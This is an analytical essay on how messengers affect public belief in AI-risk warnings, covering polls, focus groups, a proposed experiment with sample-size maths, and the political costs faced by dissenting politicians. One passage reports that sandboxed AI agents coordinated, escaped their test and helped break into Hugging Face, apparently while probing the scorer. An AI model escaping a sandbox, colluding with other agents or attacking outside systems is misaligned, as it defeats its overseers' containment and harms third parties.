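Most campaigns against superintelligence need voters to believe their messengers, whereas the Soviet scientists at Pugwash could do their work without the American public believing them. There is little direct evidence about whom voters believe on superintelligence. Several polls, focus groups and experiments from 2025 and 2026 address the question indirectly, but only one of them randomly assigned a speaker to a message about AI, in that case a message about electricity.

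### An incident in place of a messenger

In late July 2026, a research firm used dial tests to measure how groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to a script in favor of regulating AI. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence as they hear it. The script's case for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

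For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. METR later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had helped break into Hugging Face. Most people in the focus groups had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Participants stopped treating warnings of future catastrophes as fearmongering, and conservatives grudgingly accepted some regulation.

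A suspicious listener can dismiss Amodei's warnings about AI as an attempt to advertise it or shut out competitors. The attack is harder to dismiss this way because it embarrassed one company and damaged another. But it supports a narrower claim than the executives made. It shows that a large group of agents can get out of a test and work together on something nobody asked for. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is much less serious than trying to kill people.

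The focus groups are weak evidence that the incident made the difference. Engagious gives no group sizes, and focus groups are usually small. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the attack, and the script changed in other ways too. The August version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could a few more weeks of news.

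Engagious names no client, but it calls the script it was improving "pro-safety" and the rival script the "opposition", so its purpose was evidently to find words that would win support for regulation. Engagious also rewrote the script itself, which gives it some reason to judge the new version favorably.

Two larger studies suggest that the content of the July script may have been as much of a problem as the executives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Conservatives might therefore have rejected the same warning from anyone. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake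 or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Every story increased their concern, but stories about one victim increased it more than stories told with statistics. The attack on Hugging Face was also a story, though it had no single human victim.

The executives were also poor messengers for reasons that have little to do with surprise. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the 4,655 people surveyed in December 2025 had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion of it. In another of the firm's surveys, only 27 percent trusted technology companies even somewhat to develop AI responsibly. Many listeners probably saw Amodei as just another technology executive, and the script paired him with Musk, about whom most of them already had strong feelings. Nobody can tell from these groups which of the three put conservatives off.

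Whether campaigners need a better messenger depends partly on which policy they want. In the July groups, people supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six did not include a ban on superintelligence, which would be much harder to justify to someone who isn't worried about losing control of it.

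### Separating the speaker from the words

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested quotations about AI without naming the speakers. For the Institute for Family Studies, they surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. They showed people quotations, in random order, from five public figures, including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI.

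| Source of the quotation | Main point | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should cultivate moral judgment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI hurts workers and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral duty, not a risk to fear | 32% |

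People who saw no names were judging only the words, so the table does not show that the pope was the most popular messenger. His words were the easiest to accept, because disagreeing meant objecting to engineers thinking about right and wrong. Neither his sentence nor Hawley's warned of catastrophe. The last column makes voters' rejection of the more optimistic quotations look firmer than it was. Only 18 percent disagreed with Altman's, so 44 percent took neither side.

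The survey's 60 percent figure is only a baseline and doesn't measure the pope's influence, because no second, randomly chosen group saw his name.

The institute opposes preemption, a federal ban on state AI laws. Toscano also signed the May letter asking Trump to require government approval of powerful models. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as they could, and some participants complained that the survey favored the industry. But Toscano and Stone chose the sentence that represented each man, and a blander one from Altman or a more alarming one from Leo could have reversed the order.

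They also ran a randomized experiment that came closer to testing messengers. Each participant considered a Democratic or a Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favored Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favored Democrats who would do the same. This bears on whether a Republican can criticize AI companies without losing votes, but it doesn't show whether anyone would believe a Republican who warned about losing control of AI.

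In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters to choose between two views of government oversight, and named the person behind each. The poll was conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Sacks, whom the question described as the former White House AI czar, wanted to "let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to "make sure that things stay safe". According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71 percent chose Bessent's view and 12 percent chose Sacks's.

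Both men had served Trump, so party can't explain the gap. Bessent may have benefited a little from still holding office, which Sacks did not. More likely, most people preferred the statement about safety to the one about cooking. To test this, the pollsters would have had to show some voters the same two statements with the names swapped.

The same poll tested Trump as a messenger, again without a comparison. It found that 77 percent of these Republicans would support him in negotiating AI rules with China. But ARI had asked them to imagine Trump forcing China to accept American rules, with America setting the global standard. Few Republicans would object to that outcome, and a treaty that also bound American companies might have been less popular.

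Another question reminded respondents that Trump had called, on Fox News, for safeguards against uncontrolled AI agents that might undermine the financial system, and 89 percent agreed with him. So Trump was giving Republicans a mild version of the warning four months before his "hoax" posts. His name may have added little support. His plan to have the government test models had 77 percent support, while 85 percent supported independent audits in a question that didn't mention him. But these were different policies, so the poll can't show how much difference his name made.

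POLITICO's *What do people know about data centers?* reports that in a survey of more than 2,000 people, views of data centers swung noticeably when people associated them with Trump. This is some evidence that voters' feelings about the president can shape their opinions on a subject related to AI risk, and perhaps they would shape opinions on superintelligence too.

Unlike nameless quotations, live events present the speaker and the argument together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Any change in their fear of AI could have come from the speaker, the argument or the discussion. People who choose to attend a talk about extinction are also unlike most voters.

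Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned the source. Some of their 2,142 American participants read that AI could cut buildings' energy use, and others read that AI could consume as much electricity as a whole country. Half of each group learned this from a scientific source and half from a news article, while a fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 to 100.

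| Message | Change when the source was scientific | Change when the source was a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes energy | -28.4 | -30.4 |

*Changes are relative to people who read nothing.*

The content of the message made a difference of about 50 points, compared with at most 2 points for its source. The source had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and with so many outcomes tested, that could easily be chance. The researchers had funding from a Canadian public research council and no obvious stake in the result.

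This result doesn't show that messengers never matter. Brodeur and colleagues changed only a few words, such as "scientists" to "news", and neither source would surprise readers or belong to their political side. The texts also gave specific figures, so readers had less reason to rely on the source. A forecast that people will lose control of superintelligence can't include such figures, so the speaker might matter more.

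### The missing experiment

A better study would keep the warning the same and vary both how surprising the speaker is and whether they are on the reader's side. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) kept the message the same in a study of 1,601 Americans, to test whether it persuades people less when it is labeled as AI-written.

A test could attribute a warning about AI to an invented senator, so that participants' opinions of Hawley or Sanders don't affect the results. Every participant would read the same paragraph, in which the senator says that companies may lose control of superintelligence and asks for a ban. A computer would randomly assign him a party, Republican or Democrat, and a ten-year record of either demanding rules for technology companies or fighting them. A record of fighting rules would make the warning unexpected whatever his party, which a party label alone can't do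 while both parties are divided over AI.

Half the participants would be Republicans and half Democrats, and each would have an even chance of reading about a senator from their own party. This would keep the researchers from mistaking a difference between Republican and Democratic readers for an effect of the speaker.

The next table shows how different theories predict a warning's messenger will affect support for the ban, compared with giving the warning with no name attached. The effects are in standard deviations, and their sizes are invented.

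| Theory | Expected, own side | Unexpected, own side | Expected, other side | Unexpected, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only surprise matters | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only shared party matters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise helps only from one's own side | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the warning matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers could check whether the senator's position is unexpected by showing a separate group only his biography and asking what he is likely to say about AI. Using a separate group avoids prompting the main participants to think about whether his position is surprising. Afterward, the researchers should ask the main participants whether they regard him as one of their own, since some Republicans may stop seeing a senator who wants a ban as a real Republican.

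Three more groups would be useful. One would read the warning without a name, one would read about something unrelated, and one would read a plain account of the Hugging Face attack with no speaker. Comparing the last group with the others would test the idea Engagious found by accident. All the groups should answer separate questions about jobs and loss of control, because a warning can raise one fear without raising the other.

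*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on the wording of articles about AI that included an extremely frightening "Doomsday" packet as a check on the procedure. If even that packet changed nobody's mind, the researchers would know that one reading session was too little to produce a detectable effect.

### How many people would it take?

Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such studies would detect it. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, they need

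people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

or about 3,100 in all. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one study in twenty when there is no effect, and the 0.84 provides the 80 percent power. Brodeur and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.2 and calculated that they needed 394 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

About 3,100 people spread over the four groups would be enough to test whether surprise helps on average, because the researchers could compare everyone who read the unexpected senator with everyone who read the expected one. The third theory in the table is much harder to test. It predicts an interaction, which means that the effect of surprise depends on whose side the senator is on. Researchers measure an interaction by subtracting one difference from another:

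(unexpected − expected, own side) − (unexpected − expected, other side) = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1

Chance errors now add up across four groups instead of two, so each group has to be twice as large, about 3,140 people. With twice as many groups, the total is about 12,500. If 15 percent drop out or fail attention checks, as Brodeur and colleagues anticipated, the researchers would have to recruit about 14,700. The three extra groups of 1,570 each would add another 4,700.

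Samples of that size are feasible. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI and politics. Brodeur's team paid participants 75 cents each, and at that rate paying 12,500 people would cost less than $10,000 before the recruitment website's fees. A sample with enough Republicans would probably cost more, but still much less than a national advertising campaign.

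Asking people about AI before they read the warning could make the study cheaper still. If their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample roughly in half, to about 6,400. But people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it, or may guess what the researchers are looking for.

The more serious risk is that an interaction of 0.1 is too optimistic. That is slightly more than the average effect of a climate message, and it equals 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. When Blue Rose Research tested messages about AI for candidates for governor, the best one raised support by 1.9 points. The firm was working for a climate coalition and measured support for candidates rather than fear of AI, but its results show how little most messages do. If the true interaction were 0.05, the study would need about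 50,000 people.

A test with 12,500 people would be useful even if it estimated the interaction at zero, because the margin of error would be about 0.07 in either direction. Campaigners would learn from such a result that, at least after a single reading, surprise helps a speaker from the listener's own side at most slightly more than it helps one from the other side.

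## What speaking out costs, and how surprise wears off

A real senator who warns about AI risks having his party's politicians and voters decide that he no longer belongs. Experiments that use an invented senator leave this risk out. The risk helps make a real senator believable, since he would have little reason to take it if he did not fear AI. But if his party does disown him, he loses the audience that campaigners wanted him to reach.

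A hypothetical example shows when losing listeners outweighs being more persuasive. Suppose a Republican persuades 2 percent of his Republican listeners with a warning that does him no harm, and 5 percent with one that ends his career. If 1,000 Republicans listen to the first warning, he persuades 20. If the second makes 700 of them stop listening, he persuades only 15 of the remaining 300. He persuades more people with the second warning only if more than 400 keep listening. Democrats never considered him one of their own, so he has no such loyalty to lose with them.

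### Are groups hardest on their own members?

In a 1988 study by the psychologist José Marques and two colleagues, Belgian students rated a likable Belgian above a likable North African, but an unlikable Belgian below an unlikable North African. Law students showed the same pattern when they judged good and bad speeches that supposedly came from either a law student or a student of French. Psychologists call this tendency to judge a bad member of one's own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider the black sheep effect. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) describes these experiments and the usual explanation, that people protect their group's good name by disowning the member who threatens it.

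The more relevant evidence is about people who violate a group's norms, since a politician who breaks with his party need not be unlikable. Bettencourt and five colleagues (2015) combined 536 comparisons from 136 studies. When a norm-breaker was otherwise described neutrally, members of his own group rated him 0.72 standard deviations below a comparable outsider, so a randomly chosen rating of the outsider would be higher than one of the insider about 69 percent of the time. The gap disappeared when the norm-breaker was described favorably. Republicans may therefore not punish a dissenter at all if they think he is right about AI.

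The effect may also be much weaker than those figures suggest. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that many of the classic experiments were very small, including one that divided 37 people among four groups. They ran six new experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. Some Americans read about either American or foreign basketball fans who started a fight at the 2016 Olympics. Participants judged insiders and outsiders almost identically, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

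These experiments had their own weakness, because a fan who starts a fight has not betrayed anything that defines Americans. Coull and colleagues cite a study in which the black sheep effect appeared only for qualities that mattered to the group's identity. Supporting its presidential candidate surely matters to a party's identity. Around the 2024 election, Loustau and Young (2026), in *Redefining Loyalty*, surveyed Republicans who supported the Democrat Kamala Harris, along with 340 Republicans who supported Trump and 294 Democrats.

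Trump's supporters felt about as cold toward the Republicans who backed Harris as they did toward Democrats. The difference was 3 points on a scale from -100 to 100, which could easily be chance. The dissenters had lost the goodwill that people usually feel toward their own side. Voting for the other party's candidate is a much bigger break than disagreeing with a president about AI, so someone who dissents on AI should expect a milder reaction.

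Trump's supporters felt warmer toward dissenters they saw as real Republicans, and toward those they expected to support the party again. This may be because they forgave a single lapse, or because people see those they already like as loyal. Six weeks before the election, Trump's supporters felt warmer toward dissenters they thought put country before party, but a week before it they felt colder toward such dissenters. A Republican who breaks with Trump on AI shortly before an election may therefore lose more goodwill among his supporters than one who does so the following spring.

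### How people explain away an exception

Listeners can also discount a dissenter without disliking him. Psychologists call it subtyping when people treat someone who breaks a stereotype as an exception and keep the stereotype. In 1983 Renee Weber and Jennifer Crocker gave people descriptions of members of an occupation, such as corporate lawyers, that partly contradicted the stereotype. The same amount of contrary information was either concentrated in a few members, who were completely unlike the stereotype, or spread across many. People revised the stereotype less when the information was concentrated, since a few glaring exceptions were easier to set aside.

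Kunda and Oleson (1995), in *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, studied how people justify discounting a person who contradicts a stereotype, such as an introverted lawyer. Participants who learned nothing else about the lawyer adjusted their view of lawyers in general. Those who also learned that he worked for a small firm did not, nor did those who learned that he worked for a large one. The size of the firm had nothing to do with introversion, but it gave people an excuse to treat him as a special case.

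A Republican who wants to keep believing that sensible conservatives don't fear AI could use almost any detail in a politician's biography to dismiss that politician's concerns. One dissenter might be written off as a populist, another as a former technology worker and a third as a lifelong eccentric. After Trump's "hoax" posts, his allies attributed any skepticism about unrestrained AI to effective altruists, according to Nicastro, which gave Republicans another excuse to dismiss dissenters.

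People who care most about a group may work hardest to find such an excuse. Coull and colleagues asked 63 psychology students to read about four psychologists, one of them incompetent and cold, while a tape played facts about Andorra. Students who identified strongly with psychologists judged the bad one more harshly and remembered less of what the tape said while they were reading about him, which suggests he took up more of their attention. But Loustau and Young found that Trump supporters who identified strongly as Republicans were no colder toward the dissenters than those who identified weakly.

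### What Bob Inglis lost

Bob Inglis represented a very conservative district in South Carolina. He says he dismissed climate change during his first six years in Congress, in the 1990s, because Al Gore believed in it. When he ran again in 2004, his son had just turned 18 and told him to do better on the environment. Inglis later visited Antarctica, where scientists showed him what ice cores record about the atmosphere, and the Great Barrier Reef. In 2009 he proposed a tax on carbon emissions that would pay for a cut in payroll taxes. In June 2010 he lost the Republican runoff to a local prosecutor, Trey Gowdy, by about 70 percent to 30.

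Inglis had given Republican voters many reasons to reject him besides his acceptance of climate science, which climate campaigners often present as the cause of his defeat. He had voted for the 2008 bank bailout and against sending more troops to Iraq. He had also voted to rebuke Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at President Obama. At a public meeting in 2009, he advised his constituents to turn off Glenn Beck, and they booed him. Republicans were also angry at incumbents in 2010, when he lost. In Utah, the party had already refused to renominate Senator Bob Bennett, who had supported the bailout but had not campaigned for a carbon tax.

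Jeff Flake, a Republican congressman from Arizona, co-sponsored Inglis's carbon tax bill but, unlike Inglis, had opposed the bailout. Arizona Republicans renominated him in 2010, and he won a Senate seat two years later. The two men differed in other ways, and Flake did not make climate his cause as Inglis did, but his career suggests that Republican voters could overlook support for a carbon tax from someone they otherwise trusted. Inglis has called accepting climate change his most enduring heresy. It probably hurt him, but he might well have lost anyway.

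In 2012 he founded an organization, now called republicEn, that promotes free-market climate policies to conservatives. Three years later the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave him its Profile in Courage Award. Although his own voters had removed him from office, Goldberg's videos, in which he appeared, apparently changed some minds among Republicans elsewhere.

### A Utah Republican defies the White House

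Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked in sales at Google, is the clearest recent case of a conservative who risked his career over AI regulation. His 2026 bill, HB 286, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Josh Hawley's federal bill. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

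The White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it never became law. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the state Senate. Utah Public Radio (2026), which covered the debate, reports instead that the House majority leader moved to set it aside and the House never took a final vote. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), a local child-safety advocate blamed the memo for the bill's failure.

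Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and attacked AI money in politics. On June 23 he beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. The result suggests that Republicans don't punish everyone who crosses Trump on AI, but it doesn't show that voters rewarded Fiefia for doing so. McCay blamed his loss on voters' anger over gas, food and housing prices, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). He had also sponsored the law that gave Utah a new state flag, which many conservatives disliked. The president of the state Senate and another conservative legislator lost their primaries the same night, KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) reports.

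Fiefia had offended the president's staff, but many Republican officials and voters held similar views. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, publicly said that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll that month, about six in ten Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

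When Republicans have defied the White House on AI, the consequence has mostly been that their bills stalled or failed. AP reports that AI bills in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri stalled because of the administration's resistance. Ron DeSantis's bill on chatbots and children passed the Florida Senate overwhelmingly but failed in the House. Unlike voters, who cast secret ballots, Republican legislators have to justify their votes to party leaders. In one experiment that Coull and colleagues describe, people likewise judged a deviant member of their group more harshly when they had to answer to that group than to outsiders.

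A warning's credibility depends on what the speaker expected to lose by giving it, so Fiefia's victory does not make the risk he took in February count for less. But it makes the same stand look safer for the next Utah Republican, whose support for such a bill will be weaker evidence of conviction. Fiefia's own stand is also only weak evidence that he fears a catastrophe, because he argued for the bill on the House floor with the story of a teenager who he said had learned from a chatbot how to kill himself.

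### Money and insults

Technology executives and investors fund Leading the Future, a political committee that promotes light regulation. By June 2026 it had raised more than $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its main target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who was running for Congress and had championed the state's AI safety law. Few people would be surprised that a New York Democrat supports regulation, but other politicians could learn from what happened to him.

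Bores lost narrowly to a Democrat who had co-sponsored the same law, so voters can't have been rejecting the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the committee attacked him and that the backlash raised his support, though Calvin has an interest in making such attacks look futile. The spending may have had more influence on politicians who saw it and decided to say nothing, but there is no way to count them.

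Other AI money goes to politicians who favor safeguards. The committee Defending Our Values spent nearly $880,000 on advertisements for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, according to Deseret News (2026). The same network spent $1.5 million on Carlos De La Cruz, a candidate in Texas, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. Maloy used to work for the former congressman who runs the committee, so her views on AI may not be the only reason for its support. Still, a Republican who asks for AI rules may now hope for campaign spending in their favor as well as fear spending against them, and suspicious listeners can suggest that they spoke out for the money.

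Pope Leo XIV cannot be voted out, so his critics have attacked his motives instead. The investor Peter Thiel said in June 2026 that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists" and in September called him a "useful idiot" for them, according to Letters from Leo. In private lectures that Politico obtained, Thiel also suggested that the pope had taken up AI to distract people from the Church's abuse scandals. Marc Andreessen mocked Leo with a meme in November 2025 but deleted it after others in the technology industry criticized him for it.

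A pope risks little from these attacks when he speaks out, so they add little to his credibility. They could still reduce his influence. A conservative Catholic who believes Thiel can dismiss Leo as an outsider on China's side, or attribute his warnings to embarrassment about abuse. Andreessen's retreat suggests that attacking a pope can also hurt the attacker.

### Warnings that cost nothing

Some people have given much stronger warnings than Fiefia without any visible penalty. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, publicly agreed with him and kept his job, Nicastro reports. Dario Amodei called for slower development a few days later, so by then an Anthropic employee risked little by voicing the same fear. Coxon's warning is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than Hubinger's. But Hubinger's job gives him a better view of the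 technology than most people have, so his estimate is informative even if he risked nothing by giving it.

Steve Bannon doesn't seem to have lost his place in the conservative movement by dissenting either. In the week of Trump's posts, he and Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Bannon holds no office and makes his living from an audience that already distrusts Silicon Valley, so he had less to lose than a senator who needs Trump's endorsement. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez also kept their standing. Campaigners want speakers like these because their own side still trusts them, but they risk less by speaking, so their willingness to do so is weaker evidence that they are afraid.

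### The second warning and the tenth

A speaker becomes less surprising over time, even if nobody punishes him for speaking out. Once a broadcaster has warned that nobody could control a superintelligence, his listeners expect him to repeat the warning. He would probably repeat it even if the danger were small, because changing his mind in public would be embarrassing. Another warning therefore becomes more likely whether or not the risk is real, and the likelihood ratio falls.

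The next table begins with the unexpected speaker from the earlier example and a listener who gives the risk a 20 percent chance of being real. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the speaker's earlier warnings.

| Warning | Chance of it if the risk is real | Chance of it if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% |
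| Second | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 72% |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 77% |
| Fourth | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 80% |

By the fourth warning, the speaker is no more informative than the expected advocate, whose ratio was also 1.19. The listener keeps the belief gained from the first warning, but later warnings add little to it, and they add nothing if the speaker would repeat himself whatever happened. He could raise the ratio again by reporting something new, such as a test he had seen fail, or by taking a fresh risk. A sacrifice such as Coxon's resignation from Anthropic usually works only once, because the speaker can't repeat it.

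People who first hear the speaker after he has become known for his warnings will probably expect him to give them, so they will be harder to impress than earlier listeners. To give him full credit, they would have to know that he once had no such reputation and what changed his mind.

### When the position becomes normal

Surprise also wears off across a group. Suppose the first warning about AI from a Republican in a legislature has the same ratio of 6. After twenty colleagues have given warnings and kept their seats, the next might warn with probability 0.80 if the risk is real and 0.64 if it is not, a ratio of 1.25. Most of the later speakers are following the earlier ones, so a listener who counted them all as independent witnesses would become far too confident.

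Subtyping, or treating each dissenter as an exception, can delay the loss of surprise. If Republicans do this, their idea of what a Republican believes stays the same, and the next dissenter surprises them almost as much as the first. Inglis could still surprise an audience more than a decade after his defeat because most of his party had not followed him, and a speaker who stays surprising for that long has usually failed to change his group's views.

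Once a position becomes normal in a group, members who hold it no longer risk exile. In Loustau and Young's survey, Trump's supporters felt warmer toward dissenters who seemed more Republican to them, and a view many Republicans share is easier to see as Republican. Rob Portman's endorsement of same-sex marriage in 2013 was more surprising than his vote to protect it nine years later, but the vote did more for the cause. The loss of surprise is therefore a success for a campaign that wants a law, as long as the new norm lasts. But a warning from a twentieth Republican adds very little evidence for someone trying to work out whether AI is dangerous.

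Republicans who want AI regulation are already becoming less surprising. In June 2026, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Far fewer Republican politicians have said plainly that AI might kill everyone. One who did would still surprise most of his party, but he would be easier to dismiss as an exception than one who asked for safety plans.

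## Recruiting unexpected messengers and keeping them credible

When a campaign's best-known converts no longer surprise anyone, it can look for new ones. Campaigners usually start with people who already sympathize, because converting an opponent takes much longer. They brief these people, draft a letter for them to sign or find them a place to speak, and pay to promote the result to a larger audience. This helps more voters hear the warning, but it also gives skeptics a reason to think the campaign bought the warning.

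The Future of Life Institute has done most of the recruiting of unexpected messengers on AI risk. Its staff include a liaison to religious groups and a labor organizer, according to the conference website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The institute also helped arrange the October 2026 dialogue at the Vatican.

### From a few lines to 33 principles

The institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence was a few lines long and required very little of the people who signed it. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000 signatures.

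The March 2026 declaration took more work. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Max Tegmark held a trial meeting in Manhattan and then invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in January. Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The conference website lists people from the conservative Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, alongside staff of several AI safety groups. The institute wrote the preamble, and the guests worked on the principles in workshops. At least 94 percent of the guests approved each principle in the final text.

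Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told Nguyen that she and her colleagues had invited nobody from the AI industry because companies tend to dominate such meetings. She was struck by how quickly the guests agreed. But the institute had picked people who were already fed up with technology companies, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other people think. In the institute's survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The survey is better evidence, although the institute had an interest in the result.

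The published declaration has 33 principles. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports 34, perhaps because the version on the conference website lists one principle under two headings. One principle repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence, and others cover monopolies, addictive chatbots, privacy and legal personhood for AI.

More than 900 people and 313 organizations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, so a teachers' union could sign mainly to protect children, and a church to defend family life. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, which Johnnie Moore represents. Mustafa Suleyman, a Microsoft AI executive, also endorsed the declaration, although no company helped to draft it. The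 AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the union federation, signed but attached its own statement rejecting the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

### Paying for an audience

The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human" advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, Hardin announced in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). The advertisements called for "commonsense safety standards", which voters can support without thinking about extinction.

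Paying someone who already has an audience can be much more efficient than building one. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. Another group's eight-week fellowship required video creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

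A high view count doesn't show that the presenter believes the message. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Green told a newspaper that he takes the warnings seriously but leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His candor suggests that ControlAI didn't buy his opinion, but it also makes him a weak advocate for its case.

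### An assembly that disagreed

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought many of its allies together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, headlined by Bannon and Bernie Sanders (Curi, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, 2026). The program also included Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals. Nearly 300 people filled the ballroom, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The institute claims more than 650 participants, but may be counting everyone who came during the day.

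Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and restrict the exchange of chips and knowledge with China. "We're not doomers," he said. It would be hard to carry out both plans at once, since a negotiated pause needs China's cooperation. Their disagreement makes a bill harder to write, but it is fairly good evidence that the institute did not write their speeches.

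Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican congressman from Texas, may have been the most informative speaker there. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports that he said some of his free-enterprise friends had "scolded" him for raising questions about AI, and that he disagreed with Trump's claim that a strong president was enough of a safeguard. He also wondered aloud whether executives like Dario Amodei wanted a monopoly. A campaign that controlled its speakers would probably have cut that remark, because Amodei had just helped its cause by calling for a slowdown.

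### Speaking to conservatives as a conservative

Some advocates act without an invitation from a safety group. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, had warned about AI for years before he addressed the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He posted the speech on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), partly to show other advocates how to reach conservatives. The Decoder lists him among the signatories of the Humans First letter the following May.

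Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He discussed extinction first but kept it brief because he had found that many people think it too remote to worry about. He then argued that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. He compared AI systems that copy themselves to immigrants who would never assimilate, and wanted society to treat the systems' developers as traitors.

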